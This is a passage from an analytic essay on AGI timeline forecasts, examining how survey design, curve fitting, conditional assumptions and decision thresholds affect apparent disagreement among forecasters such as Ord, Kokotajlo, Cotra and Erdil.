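Conditions cause similar trouble. The August forecasts of the Automated Coder assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Other forecasts try to allow for everything, including a treaty or a war. If *s* is the chance of a deliberate slowdown, the two kinds of forecast are related by

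P(by t) = (1 − s) · P(by t | no slowdown) + s · P(by t | slowdown).

Two people with identical beliefs can report different forecasts if only one of them assumes there will be no slowdown. For example, both might give AGI a 60% chance by 2032 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and both might think a slowdown is 40% likely. The person who reports the forecast conditional on no slowdown would say 60%, while the person who reports the unconditional forecast would say 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%. They would appear to be 16 points apart, with an odds ratio of about 1.9. An analyst can correct for this only if the forecasters have also said how likely they think a slowdown is.

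### Three answers and a two-parameter curve

Analysts can add errors when they turn a few answers into a whole distribution. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match any two of the answers exactly but usually not all three.

Their method chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. It therefore gave an error of five percentage points the same weight near 99% as near 50%, although the error near 99% changes the odds far more. In an informal check, Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He also found that when a curve fitted badly, the worst error was always at the 10% or 90% point. One respondent had given a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand,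 an odds ratio of 777.

The pooled curve hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to a better measure of error, or to flexible curves that pass through all three points. Bad fits therefore have little effect on a survey's headline date, but they are a much bigger problem when comparing two individuals, especially on how likely each thinks a very early or very late arrival is.

A lognormal has the same limitation. In the year form, the median answers for every task were 5, 20 and 50 years at the 10%, 50% and 90% points. A lognormal that matches the first two puts the 90% point at 80 years instead of 50. Two half-lognormals joined at the median match all three points, but the shape between and beyond them is still a guess.

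### The dispute over "rapid" progress

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, which led to a longer argument about the question behind that figure. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute also reported a 28% chance of a "slow" scenario, in which AI is useful but not transformative.

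Both figures were really predicted shares of the panel's votes for the scenario "best matching" the level of progress at the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected to the question and to how the institute reported the answers.

Panelists had to pick the "best matching" of the three scenarios, and "slow" would be the best match even if AI stopped improving altogether. The probability that "slow" matches best is therefore higher than the probability that the events in it happen. An author of the institute's report accepted this point and promised to add the qualification.

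Bouchard also thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and using it as the minimum could push respondents towards expecting more progress. The report's author answered that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Respondents who disagreed that much about current AI could choose different scenarios for 2030 while expecting the same systems to exist.

The more serious problem was that the report treated a share of votes as a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". The report's main text presented the answers as the chance that progress would be rapid, while a footnote described them as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid".

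Suppose, adapting titotal's example, that a respondent thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Because the survey's scoring rule penalizes squared errors, this expected share is their best answer, even though it is well above the 23% probability they assign to rapid progress.

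The published 23% is weak evidence of how likely respondents think rapid progress is. The table lists the probability of rapid progress that would lead someone to answer 23% under different assumptions about the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
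| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The institute defended the design because anyone can count the panel's votes. It argued that a direct question would be impossible to score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Its researchers also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable, but wanted the survey to also ask directly for the probability of each scenario.

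The institute had corrected its wording by 2 December, but the correction can't recover the missing probabilities. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question, and others probably misread it too.

The panel's 23% is a share of votes, so it can't be compared directly with the 14% probability that economists gave a rapid scenario in the later survey by Karger and colleagues. Despite the higher figure, the panel's experts could think rapid progress less likely than the economists do.

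### What a fair comparison needs

Before treating the distance between two forecasts as disagreement, it is worth checking four things:

- Both forecasts should be about the same milestone, including whether it means capability or adoption and whether physical work counts.
- They should share the same conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown or arrival before 2100.
- Both people should have answered the same form of question. A year, a probability and a predicted share of votes are not interchangeable.
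- They should have answered at about the same time. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results of a 2024 round of the researcher survey as "coming soon", so people often set answers from 2023 beside forecasts made in 2026.

Several comparisons of AGI timelines fail at least one of these tests:

| Comparison | Milestone | Conditions | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations, 2023 | nearly the same | different | same mix | same |
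| Kokotajlo and Ord, early 2026 | different | unclear | same | close |
| Safety leaders and panel experts, 2026 | different | different | similar | about two months apart |
| Panel experts and superforecasters, 2026 | same | same | same | same |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland on the Automated Coder, August 2026 | same | same | same | same |

The two comparisons that pass all four tests give very different results. The panel's experts and superforecasters have medians only three years apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland, despite working together, differ by 41 percentage points on the probability that the Automated Coder will exist by January 2029.

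## Does overlap mean that the camps largely agree?

The best-known argument that the dispute over AGI dates is smaller than it looks comes from Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, published in March 2026. It makes four claims:

- Forecasters with distant medians mostly hold broad curves of much the same shape, and these overlap a lot.
- A good part of the public dispute comes from people describing different parts of similar curves.
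- "It could come in a few years" and "it will more likely take 10 to 20" can both be true.
- Most people should therefore hold broad timelines and stop trying to decide which camp is right.

Ord writes that substantial disagreement remains between the camps, and his advice depends on that disagreement. But a reader could easily conclude from the first three claims that the camps hold nearly the same view.

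### How broad are the curves?

Most published curves are broad. Ord describes the three curves from the 2023 dialogue, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, as having the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently". He also points to a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarized in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

The shared shape is weak evidence of agreement, though. Waiting times tend to be skewed to the right whatever the event, so the curve for the next bus can have the same shape as the curve for the next big earthquake. The disagreement is entirely in how far each curve is stretched along the time axis, which differed by a factor of ten between Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023.

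Ord's essay also quotes a narrow forecast. In February 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 90%, Amodei was 70 percentage points above Ord's figure of about 20% for the end of 2030, and their curves can overlap by at most 0.30. The two forecasts were made a year apart and describe slightly different milestones, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The claim about broad curves fits Amodei worst, and he is Ord's main example of short timelines.

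Some participants in the debate have no curve to compare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they report that the *AI 2027* team keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. They decline to give dated scenarios, which they think are meaningful only to people who already share the other side's worldview. A collection of published curves leaves such people out, so it probably makes opinion look more uniform than it is.

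### Can both statements be true?

We can test both statements against Ord's own distribution by completing his curve from its three published percentiles. The completed curve gives about a 10% chance that AGI arrives within three years, 21% within five years, and 19% in ten to twenty years. A wait of ten to twenty years is therefore more likely than one of "just a few" years if a few means three or four, and about equally likely if it means five.

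On Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026, it is false that AGI will more likely take 10 to 20 years than a few. He gave a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, and his completed curve puts only about 14% between ten and twenty years away. Someone who makes that claim therefore disagrees with him about the probabilities, and isn't just emphasizing a different part of the same curve.

The first statement is easier to agree on because "could" commits the speaker to little. With the log-spreads assumed earlier, Erdil's median of 2045 implies a 3% to 11% chance that remote work can be fully automated within three years. He and Kokotajlo could both say that this might happen, even if one thought it several times as likely as the other did.

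Ord is right that people can sound opposed while holding the same probability distribution. He suggests that people who worry about extinction talk about the next few years because AGI would matter most if it arrived early, while more conservative people talk about whatever is most probable. But he doesn't estimate how much of the public dispute this explains, and his only worked example of someone who could say both things is himself.

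### Where the shared probability lies

Kokotajlo's and Ord's early 2026 curves share about 68% of their probability. Ord's curve is lower until the start of 2032, so the overlap up to then is the 25% he put on that period. Kokotajlo's is lower afterward, so the rest of the overlap is the 43% he put on later dates. Well over half of the overlap is therefore after 2031, and about 24 points of it are after January 2037. The curves share only about 9 points before January 2029, although Kokotajlo put 28% there.

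A percentage point of probability in 2070 counts as much toward the overlap as one in 2028, even if the probability assigned to 2070 wouldn't affect what anyone in either camp does. The camps' near-term forecasts can also be very different, since two distributions that overlap by half can still differ by 50 percentage points on the probability of AGI by some date.

The camps do agree in one way about later dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, Ord and Erdil all gave their milestones at least even odds of arriving by the end of 2046. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of AGI within 30 years but now often means 10 or 20 years.

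Ord judged the overlap of the 2023 curves by eye, from a chart with transparent shading. The choice of time axis can change how large an overlap looks, though it doesn't change the calculated value. For example, forecasters A and B have medians of 5 and 20 years and an overlap of 0.49. If a chart plots their probabilities per year on a logarithmic axis without rescaling the heights, the overlapping area covers about 80% of B's shape and 20% of A's, so B seems to agree with A almost completely.

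A chart can also hide disagreement by ending too early. In the dialogue that Habryka introduced, Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. A chart ending in 2100 would leave out about a third of his probability, the part the other two forecasters were least likely to share.

### How one weight can move a median by decades

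Erdil's explanation of his forecast is the best evidence that a few disagreements can produce a large gap between medians. He gave the compute-based model a 50% chance of being right, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

This makes his forecast a mixture of two distributions:

P(T ≤ t) = w · C(t) + (1 − w) · L(t).

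Here C is the cumulative curve if the compute-based model is right, L is the curve if it is wrong, and w is the probability that it is right. In this illustration, both curves are lognormal with a log-spread of 1. C has Cotra's 2023 median of 13 years, and L has a median of 120 years. Equal weights then give an overall median of 40 years, a 36% chance of waiting more than 75 years and an 18% chance of waiting more than 175. These figures are very close to Erdil's.

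In the following table, only the weight changes.

| Weight on the compute-based model | Median wait from 2023 | Arrival by end of 2030 | Arrival by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 years | 27% | 47% |
| 90% | 15 years | 24% | 42% |
| 75% | 19 years | 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 40 years | 14% | 24% |
| 25% | 80 years | 7% | 13% |
| 0% | 120 years | 0.2% | 1% |

Lowering the weight from 75% to 50% doubles the median wait but lowers the probability for 2030 by only about 6 points. The median moves so far because the mixture has little probability between its early and late parts, which makes its cumulative curve nearly flat there.

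The overlap between two such forecasters has a simple formula. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, their densities differ by (w₁ − w₂) times the difference between the two components, so

overlap = 1 − |w₁ − w₂| · (1 − overlap of C and L).

C and L overlap by about 0.27 here. The forecast of someone who fully trusts the compute-based model therefore overlaps by 0.63 with the forecast of someone who gives that model even odds, although the two medians are 27 years apart.

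Cotra and Erdil may therefore have agreed about a great deal, including what to expect if the compute-based model was right, but they disagreed about how much weight to give that model. Cotra thought even odds would have been reasonable before seeing any evidence, and that the progress of AI as computing power grew should since have moved people strongly towards the model. Erdil replied that they could easily be missing something important, even if any particular thing they could name was unlikely to be it. He said he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

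Kokotajlo put 50% on a fast scenario to which Cotra gave 25%. She called the difference "literally one bit of evidence", which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. The odds differ by a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits, but she is still right that people can agree on nearly every argument and end up with very different dates.

### What general caution does to a curve

The later half of Erdil's forecast came more from doubt about the model than from a rival theory of how AGI would arrive. When someone in the dialogue summarized this as a huge amount of uncertainty, Erdil agreed but added that "entropy is relative", so calling one distribution over arrival dates "more uncertain" than another makes little sense without choosing a typical timescale.

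Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a continuous quantity such as time it depends on the scale. Suppose someone has no idea when in the next thousand years AGI will come. Spreading the probability evenly over those years gives a median of 500 years. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the wait, from one year to a thousand, gives a median of 32. Either distribution could represent total ignorance, but they imply very different plans. Kokotajlo asked why Erdil's process of gradual engineering should take 30 more years after 2030, and not 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he was essentially stating the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition.

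Shared caution can raise the overlap without any agreement about AI. Two confident forecasters with medians of 5 and 40 years and log-spreads of 0.5 have curves that overlap by only 0.04. If each then decides there is a 40% chance that their whole approach is mistaken, and spreads that 40% over the same broad curve, their overlap rises to 0.42. Their probabilities are now closer, and they should bet at more similar odds, but neither has accepted any of the other's reasons.

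People disagree about which way caution should move a forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has an invented character argue that anyone who might be wrong should widen their distribution and so move their median later. He leaves readers to decide whether this follows. It doesn't in general, because a forecaster may have overlooked a faster route to AGI, and correcting that mistake would move the median earlier.

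Cotra had a narrower argument for moving later. If the question is whether AGI will take more or less than four years, doubt about any point is a reason to answer "more", since there is little room for AGI to come much sooner. This argument is reasonable for a four-year median but much weaker for a forty-year one.

The participants also disagreed about how to allow for projects taking longer than expected. Kokotajlo's rule was roughly to add three years, because he thought overoptimism affects step-by-step plans much more than extrapolated trends. The reply was that delays should normally multiply the wait. Adding three years to a 4-year forecast gives 7 years and doubling it, for example, gives 8, but for a 20-year forecast the results are 23 and 40.

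### The same curve for different reasons

Two forecasters can also have identical curves today and disagree as soon as they see new evidence. Suppose both give AGI a 40% chance by 2032. One thinks this depends on whether AI can take over AI research, and the other on whether AI can get enough data from the physical world. Each gives their own condition a 50% chance of being met, and gives AGI by 2032 a 70% chance if it is met and a 10% chance if it isn't. Then a company comes close to automating its AI research. The first forecaster raises the chance of their condition from 50% to 90%, which raises their probability of AGI by 2032 to 64%. The other learns nothing relevant and stays at 40%, so the overlap between their curves falls from 1 to at most 0.76.

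In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which AI advanced rapidly from 2024 to 2026. For each stage, all three participants estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would be if events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Millions of people treat AI as a coworker, and it reportedly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
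| AI does almost all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Between the last two stages, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's odds roughly double, while Erdil's rise about 44-fold, from a probability of 30% to 95%, the same as Kokotajlo's. When questioned, Erdil said he had pictured an AI doing basically all the work of running a laboratory, which he thought would already require AGI. If the AI had automated only the research, he would have been far below 95% and might not have moved up from 30% at all. Erdil and Kokotajlo therefore gave the same answer but disagreed about how much automated research would prove. Forecasters disagreed on the same question three years later, when METR reported that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

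A more public case of agreement for different reasons is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which authors from both sides co-wrote in November 2025. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. They wrote that their predictions for the next few years "overlap quite substantially", although they disagreed wildly about the long run.

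One statement they all accepted was that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before 2029. *AI 2027* accepted it "only barely", since its three authors' medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted it because they expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Someone who gives strong AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2029 can accept the statement, and so can someone who gives it 1%.

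The two sides also agreed that AI might soon match or beat human experts on most existing tests of its abilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor thought such results were weak evidence of how easily AI could do the corresponding jobs, while the *AI 2027* authors treated some of them as important evidence that AI research would soon be automated. The two sides could therefore predict the same test scores and draw different conclusions from them.

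Both sides say their dispute is about more than dates. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", because the group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and eventually overcome the obstacles that the other side's argument relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that those obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. They add that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly.

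The AI Futures Project's new range for the probability of arrival before 2028 is 35–65%. By November 2026, anyone near the top of that range could no longer have signed the statement about 2029.

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can also disagree about what it will do. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asks readers to suppose that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. Some people think superintelligence would follow within months and then quickly produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. Others think AI would first have to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, which would still transform the world within years. She suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect research to speed up only modestly, if at all.

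The camps could all give the same probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. Cotra thinks they still disagree mainly about timelines, but about when AI will transform the physical world. Asking them for that date would reveal the disagreement.

### Should readers adopt a broad curve anyway?

Ord argues in his essay that experts' curves overlap, and that readers should adopt a broad curve because experts disagree. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first is about what experts believe and the second is about how to respond to them. Either could be true without the other.

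He defends the advice by arguing that a narrow forecast leaves very little chance that an equally informed person who disagrees sees things more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. He suggests that mixing Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's curves would be a reasonable choice for readers. If all three are lognormal with a log-spread of 1, the 2023 mixture has a median of about 13 years, the same as Cotra's, but its 80% interval is wider, at about 2 to 76 years compared with 3.6 to 47 for hers.

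The extra width comes entirely from disagreement, so the more the experts' curves overlap, the less their disagreement justifies widening a forecast. Ord's advice still holds because he has another reason for it. If all the experts held the same broad curve, a reader who trusted them should hold it too.

Following the advice would also create overlap. If Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had all adopted the mixture, their overlap would have risen to 1, but this would have settled nothing about the compute-based model. Forecasters who defer to one another create overlap in a similar way, to a lesser extent. In a later comment on the dialogue, Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and others with more practical experience of the newest AI. Any similarity between her dates and theirs is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

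It is also unclear whose curves belong in the mixture. "Half the time" fits two equally reliable people, but readers of this debate have to choose among company heads, professional forecasters, academics and people who refuse to give dates. A mixture of AI safety leaders would have a much earlier median than a mixture of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Someone who follows the advice to be broad still has to decide how much probability to put before 2030.

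Narayanan and Kapoor object to looking for a middle ground. They think their view and that of *AI 2027* are each coherent, that combining parts of both risks inconsistency, and that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong "wholesale". This is a good objection to a theory that combines assumptions from both sides, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of forecasts. Someone can give each view a 50% chance without believing that the truth lies between them, much as Erdil did with the compute-based model.

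A broad curve made this way may narrow, because evidence that favours one view would shift most of the probability to it. In the two-part example based on Erdil's forecast, raising the weight on the compute-based model from 50% to 90% cuts the median wait from 40 years to 15.

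## When does the remaining difference change a decision?

Most decisions affected by AGI timelines depend on only a small part of the probability distribution. Someone considering a PhD mainly needs the probability that AGI will arrive before the degree has proved worthwhile. Above some probability, called the decision threshold, a quicker option is better. Two people who disagree about AGI will choose differently only if their probabilities fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so they could be fifty percentage points apart and still make the same choice.

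### A three-year project or a nine-year one

Suppose forecasters A and B, whose median waits are 5 and 20 years, can each choose between a small project that pays off after three years and a larger one that pays off after nine. Both projects are worthless if AGI arrives before they pay off. Each one's expected value is therefore its payoff times the probability that AGI has not arrived by then.

| | A | B |
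|---|---|---|
| No AGI within three years | 70% | 97% |
| No AGI within nine years | 28% | 79% |
| Payoff the longer project needs, relative to the shorter | 2.5 times | 1.23 times |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. A and B both choose the shorter project if the longer one pays 10% more, and both choose the longer one if it pays three times as much. They choose differently only when the longer project pays between 1.23 and 2.5 times as much as the shorter one.

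If the short project's payoff is 1 and the long project's is 2, A expects 0.70 from the short project and 0.56 from the long one, so A chooses the short one. B expects 0.97 from the short project and 1.58 from the long one, so B chooses the long one. By A's probabilities, B's choice has an expected value 20% lower than A's. By B's probabilities, A's choice has an expected value 38% lower than B's.

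If AGI arrives within three years, both projects are worthless, so A and B's disagreement about that period doesn't affect the choice. The choice depends on the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by year nine, given that it hasn't arrived by year three. A puts this at 40% and B at 81%, and dividing 1 by these figures gives the ratios of 2.5 and 1.23 again.

The early 2026 forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Toby Ord produce a similar range. On Kokotajlo's curve, a project that delivers results by January 2037 has to be worth 3 times as much as one that delivers them by January 2029 to be as good a choice. On Ord's curve, completed from his percentiles as before, it has to be worth about 1.7 times as much.

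These examples ignore that someone who finishes a three-year project can start another. If A and B could each do three short projects in a row, the nine-year project would have to produce 5.0 times as much value as one short project for A, and 3.4 times as much for B. Both thresholds are higher than in the examples, but the range in which A and B disagree is proportionally narrower.

Unfinished work may also keep some value after AGI arrives. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI researchers could take up even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda, and that without one they would have to rely more on their own judgment. If unfinished projects keep half their value, the thresholds in the original example fall to 1.33 for A and 1.10 for B. Very few real choices between projects are close enough to lie between those two thresholds.

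### Insurance against an early arrival

A long project loses value if AGI comes early, and a precaution against early AGI is useful only in that case. By a rule used in weather forecasting, protection against an event is worth buying on average when the event's probability is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it prevents. Stephenson (2025) applies this rule to rare and severe events in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, and takes one-tenth as a typical value of C/L for people who use weather warnings.

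With the same ratio for AGI, A and B disagree about whether to prepare for arrival by the end of 2028, because A's probability of 18% is above the 10% threshold and B's 1.1% is below it. They agree about preparing for arrival by the end of 2035, even though the gap between them grows from 17 points to 51, because their probabilities of 72% and 21% are both above the threshold. Kokotajlo and Ord would have been in the same position in early 2026, because they gave about 17% and 4% for the end of 2027, on either side of the threshold, and about 50% and 20% for the end of 2030, both above it.

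Whether percentage points or ratios matter more depends on the kind of decision. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by some date and another gives it 10%. For a long project that pays off only if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the first person multiplies the payoff by 0.99 and the second by 0.90. The second person therefore values the project about 9% less than the first, which will rarely change the decision.

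The same gap can determine whether a precaution is worth buying. If the precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 5%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% expects it to save $200,000 and shouldn't buy it, while someone at 10% expects it to save $2 million and should. Two people at 50% and 59% are also nine points apart, but both would buy it.

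Another way to measure a disagreement is to count the precautions that two forecasters would disagree about. If the probability thresholds for taking the available precautions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, forecasters who gave probabilities of 1% and 10% would disagree about 9% of the precautions, and so would forecasters who gave 50% and 59%. But the costs of precautions and the losses they guard against vary by orders of magnitude. If the thresholds were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, the first pair would disagree about a third of the precautions and the second pair about 2%. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore the better measure of disagreement for cheap insurance against very large losses.

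Doctors use the same rule to decide when to test or treat a patient. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must think that missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% probability means odds of one to four. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. Two governments with the same AGI forecast could therefore prepare differently because they disagree about how bad it would be to be caught unprepared.

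They could also disagree about whether preparing would work. If the $1 million precaution prevents only half of the $20 million loss, the threshold doubles to 10%, and the person at 10% no longer has a clear reason to buy it. Risk aversion lowers the threshold. Stephenson finds that a user who wants to limit the largest losses as well as the average loss should accept more false alarms. In his main example, the best false-alarm rate rises from 8% to 23%.

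### Books and presidential terms

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies this kind of reasoning to whether he should write another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to make a difference, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at one in five, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about risks to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time to write another, but he now thinks he overrated that argument.

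With an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive within the five years, the book only has to be 1.25 times as good as an option that has its effect immediately. Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve gave roughly even odds of AGI over the same period, so by his probabilities the book would have to be about twice as good. Ord says that people's best option is often several times better than their next best. If the book is that much better than the alternative, it is the right choice under both Ord's and Kokotajlo's probabilities.

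The threshold is even higher under the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Someone who accepts the top of its range, a 65% chance that AGI arrives before 2028, can expect at most 35% of the value of any work whose benefits come later. A book would have to be nearly three times as valuable as its quickest alternative to be the better choice.

When Ord divides Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term, transformative AI is most likely to arrive in the next term, but that term gets only 35%, and the current one gets 28%. A proposal that suits only one of these terms would therefore probably be designed for the wrong one, which matters because conditions could change a lot between terms. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the same president and mostly the same companies to be in charge. By 2035, other companies could lead, China could be making its own advanced chips, and AI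 could have caused double-digit unemployment.

He also warns politicians against using uncertainty as an excuse to choose whichever date they like. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better, because he expects it to last until AI is already changing the world.

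### How leverage can reverse a plan

The examples so far weight each arrival date only by its probability. A commenter on Ord's essay agreed with much of it, but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival because the same effort would improve the outcome more if AGI comes soon. In that case, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger is probably greater, and it is easier to see what would help. The commenter added that work meant for an early arrival is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

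Part of this disagreement may be about dates. The reply gave AI research a 50% chance of being fully automated within five years, compared with Ord's 20% for transformative AI, although automated research would probably come first.

Ord agrees that neglect makes early work more valuable, and he wants governments and academics to prepare more for AGI arriving early. But he thinks the people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He therefore suspects they underrate work that needs five or more years, such as founding a research field or building a movement. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

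A simple rule shows how leverage and probability combine. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives before some date, and let λ be the leverage of work aimed at early arrival divided by the leverage of work aimed at late arrival. Early work is the better choice if

λ · p/(1 − p) > 1.

For arrival by the end of 2035, A's odds are 2.6 and B's are 0.27. If λ is 1, A works on early arrival and B on late arrival. If λ is 5, both work on early arrival, because B switches once λ exceeds 3.7. Their odds differ by a factor of 9.6, so a tenfold disagreement about leverage would affect this choice about as much as their disagreement about 2035.

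Guesses about leverage do vary that much. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI in the 50 years after that. One of his models assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

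The median guess was that the later problem would eventually receive ten times the resources, which makes extra work on the early problem ten times as effective. Another factor of 1.5 accounts for knowing better what will help. Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by this estimate work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as work on the later one.

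His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost decades later. Future resources then cancel out, and the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so the later problem is now the better one to work on.

Individual researchers' estimates of the relative probability of early arrival varied tenfold, from 0.17 to 1.7. Their estimates of the resource ratio varied about twentyfold, from 1.4 to 30. The researchers had discussed the probabilities with each other but not the resources, which may partly explain why the resource estimates varied more. Cotton-Barratt notes that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

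Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* gives an example in which leverage alone reverses a choice. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that would make them 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. If their median date is the end of 2033 and they treat it as a deadline, taking the degree and skipping it come out equal, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years of ordinary work.

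The post then replaces the deadline with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Its figures, which Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, are 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Going straight to work covers the first three periods, which total 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points. Taking the degree misses the first period but multiplies the other 45 points by 1.4, which gives 63, so the degree is the better choice.

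If work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in the following eight years, going straight to work is worth 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, while the degree is still worth 63. Going straight to work is the better choice at any multiplier above 1.2. Two people who agree about every date will therefore choose differently if one thinks early work has ordinary leverage and the other thinks it has three times as much. According to the post, its multipliers, adapted from a survey about a slightly different question, may be totally wrong.

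Work aimed at early AGI does not obviously have more leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote it, separately estimated that a future without a takeover would be 29% and 54% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. If the two scenarios were equally likely, a person would therefore have to be able to reduce takeover risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it.

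They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders should focus on dates nearer 2035, because spending large sums well takes time. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should focus on later dates, such as 2045. All three groups could hold the same timeline distribution. The estimates are fragile, though, and according to the note, making them on another day could have changed which scenario came out best.

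Beliefs about danger can have the same effect. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may expect one mainly if AI comes unusually early, which gives them a reason to focus on scenarios where it does. People who think catastrophe is very likely may see hope only if AI comes late, so they have a reason to focus on late arrival. Delaney tentatively suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's distribution. That would be about 3 years for A and 12 for B, so both plans would move earlier, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

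### One career or a whole portfolio

A person can usually have only one full-time job, but a funder can divide a budget. This makes the funder's decision much less sensitive to small disagreements. Suppose a funder has to split money between work for early arrival and work for late arrival, and that the benefit of each kind of work grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it. If *x* is the share for early arrival, the funder wants to maximize

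p · ln x + (1 − p) · ln(1 − x).

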